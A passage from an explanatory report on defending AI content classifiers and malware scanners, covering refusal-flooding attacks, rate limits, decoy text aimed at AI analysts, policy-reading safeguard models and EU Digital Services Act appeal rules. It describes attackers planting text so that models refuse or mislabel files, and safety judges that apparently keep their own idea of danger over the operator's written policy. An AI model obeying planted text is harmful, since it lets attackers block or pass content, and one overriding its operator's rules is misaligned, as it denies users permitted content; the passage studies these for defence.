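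The attacker has stopped most of those honest users from getting their files through, even though the malware hasn't passed, so failing closed has become a means of denial of service. The attacker may benefit again if the operator switches to failing open to clear the backlog, because the held malware would then pass. Even if the operator doesn't switch, the attacker gains from the delay that ESET and Cisco Talos warn about.

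A second model reduces the work but needs to refuse different things from the first. GLM-5.3's success with the fingerprinting script is encouraging, but one planted document can often block many models. Sharing other software can cause the same problem. In one of Evron's tests, four of six tools skipped the same file because they used similar rules to select files. But if the second model runs only after a refusal, it avoids the main drawback of Karne's stacked monitors, since it can't add false alarms on files the first model has already judged.

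The best choice also depends on what the service does. A company can often wait an hour before installing a software package, so holding the package is reasonable. For a chatbot, an answer that arrives the next day is little better than a refusal. Sending the question to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, gives the user an answer in the meantime.

### Rate limits and decoys as a warning sign

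A daily limit on how many files from each source can go to human review can help resist a flood. Suppose the attacker sends the 6,000 files from ten accounts, so that each account causes 200 refusals. A limit of 20 reviews per account reduces the extra work from 2,000 reviews to 200. The limit does nothing if the attacker uses 1,000 accounts, because each one then causes only two refusals. It still makes the attack harder if accounts are difficult to obtain.

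Files above the limit must stay on hold. If the scanner passed them, an attacker could use up the limit with harmless decoys and then send the malware. A strict limit can hurt innocent people who share a source, such as everyone who publishes through the same software library. The operator could set a higher limit for sources with a good record, though an attacker who stole such an account would get the higher limit too.

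Decoys can also help the scanner decide which files to examine first. In the example, 3.4% of refused files are malicious on an ordinary day (7 of 207), but only 0.3% during the flood (7 of 2,207). A refusal by itself is therefore a weak signal, and the attacker can weaken it further. The kind of text in the file may be a better signal. Fetterman reports that Talos treats language aimed at AI analysts as one.

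But the scanner shouldn't treat a decoy as proof that a file is malicious. If it blocked every file with a decoy, someone could get a rival's open-source project blocked by slipping one in. A better response is to move the file up the queue, run the non-language checks, and have the model analyse the code again without the planted text. Published studies of decoys haven't tested how well rate limits or this order of work would hold up against a deliberate flood of files.

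### Classifiers that read a written policy

An operator can also write its own rules for the classifier. A hospital might allow detailed questions about overdoses that a school would block, and the operator of a malware scanner might specify that a weapons reference in a comment is not a reason to stop.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which take their policy as input at run time, are meant for such cases. The main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model's label was right for every policy.

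| Model | Items labelled correctly under every policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% |

These scores understate the models' accuracy on each policy because one mistake makes the whole item wrong. With five policies and independent errors, for example, a score of 46% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. The comparison with the original gpt-oss models is more informative, and shows that training a model to apply written policies helps considerably.

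OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading models on complex risks. Those models are also slow and need a lot of computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select which content its internal version checks. The policy has no effect on content those classifiers don't select.

Text planted in the content could also mislead a policy-reading classifier, which has to obey one text while judging another. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the models break a rule in their main instructions. The larger safeguard model kept to the rule 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the original gpt-oss model. For the smaller versions, the figures were 51% and 64%. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, which isn't the safeguard models' intended use, so the results don't show how often planted text would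 change a label. They are still a reason to separate the policy clearly from the content.

### Models that stick to their own idea of safety

A model given the policy may also make little use of it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as safety judges, including three designed for safety work. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges were about as accurate without any definition of "unsafe" as with a conventional one. An ordinary accuracy test therefore can't show whether a judge is using the policy.

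The researchers then changed the definition. One version made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive category unsafe, even neutral information. To follow the new definitions, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5% on average.

The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with their training. When the researchers defined only ball sports as unsafe, most judges made no mistakes on prompts about sport. But the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misjudged between 15% and 45% of the dangerous prompts that had nothing to do with sport. They apparently kept applying their usual idea of danger.

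When the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort prompts into class 1 or class 2 under the same rules, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the new definitions. They still didn't change them often enough, but they became more accurate. This is good evidence that the judges understood the rules and that the idea of safety made them less responsive to changes in them.

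Most of the judges were general-purpose models, so a model trained to read policies might adapt better. OpenAI's scores suggest this, but they don't measure what happens when a policy contradicts the model's earlier safety training. An operator can test this by changing a rule and checking whether the affected verdicts change. Neutral class names are also easy to try. But Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge may be more vulnerable to false information. In their tests, irrelevant background information did little damage, but it wasn't written to mislead the judges.

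### Reasons, notices and appeals

Any design will wrongly block some content, so people need a way to discover and correct these errors. A useful notice gives a code for the rule that was applied, shows whether the flagged text came from the user or another source, and explains how to appeal. A code that pointed to the talk page would probably have shortened the twelve-hour search for the string that stopped the Wikipedia agent Tom.

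An attacker can learn from the notice too. The operator can limit this by naming the rule and the source without revealing the score or the exact words that triggered the classifier. That gives an honest user less information, so a person handling the appeal should be able to see the full record. An appeal also needs a different check, because the same classifier reading the same text will probably make the same mistake.

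The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes some of this compulsory for services that host users' content. Article 17 requires a service to give users a clear statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their content, or suspends their account, because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must include the relevant facts, the rule applied, any use of automated tools, and how to challenge the decision.

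Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20 but not from Article 17.

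Article 20 is unclear about how much human work it requires. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024), a website about constitutional law, argues that the wording seems to let staff supervise the system without examining every complaint. The Act's introductory text supports a stricter reading, since it says that complaint systems that use automation should be subject to human review. The difference matters for errors caused by topic, because a supervisor who checks only overall statistics could miss a classifier that consistently blocks one small group of users.

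Under Article 23, platforms must, after a warning, temporarily stop processing notices or complaints from anyone who often submits manifestly unfounded ones. They must consider the number of such submissions, their share of the total, how serious the abuse is and, where possible, the person's intention. This works somewhat like a rate limit by source, and a network like the one Meta removed in Vietnam could evade either by spreading its false reports over many accounts so that none stands out.

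The rule also doesn't cover someone who gets a post blocked by planting text or altering a picture, because that person never submits a notice. Chatbot users may have even less protection, because the Act's rules on reasons and complaints concern restrictions on content that users provide, and declining to answer a question doesn't clearly count as one. A user whose harmless question is refused will often have to rely on whatever explanation and appeal the company chooses to offer.
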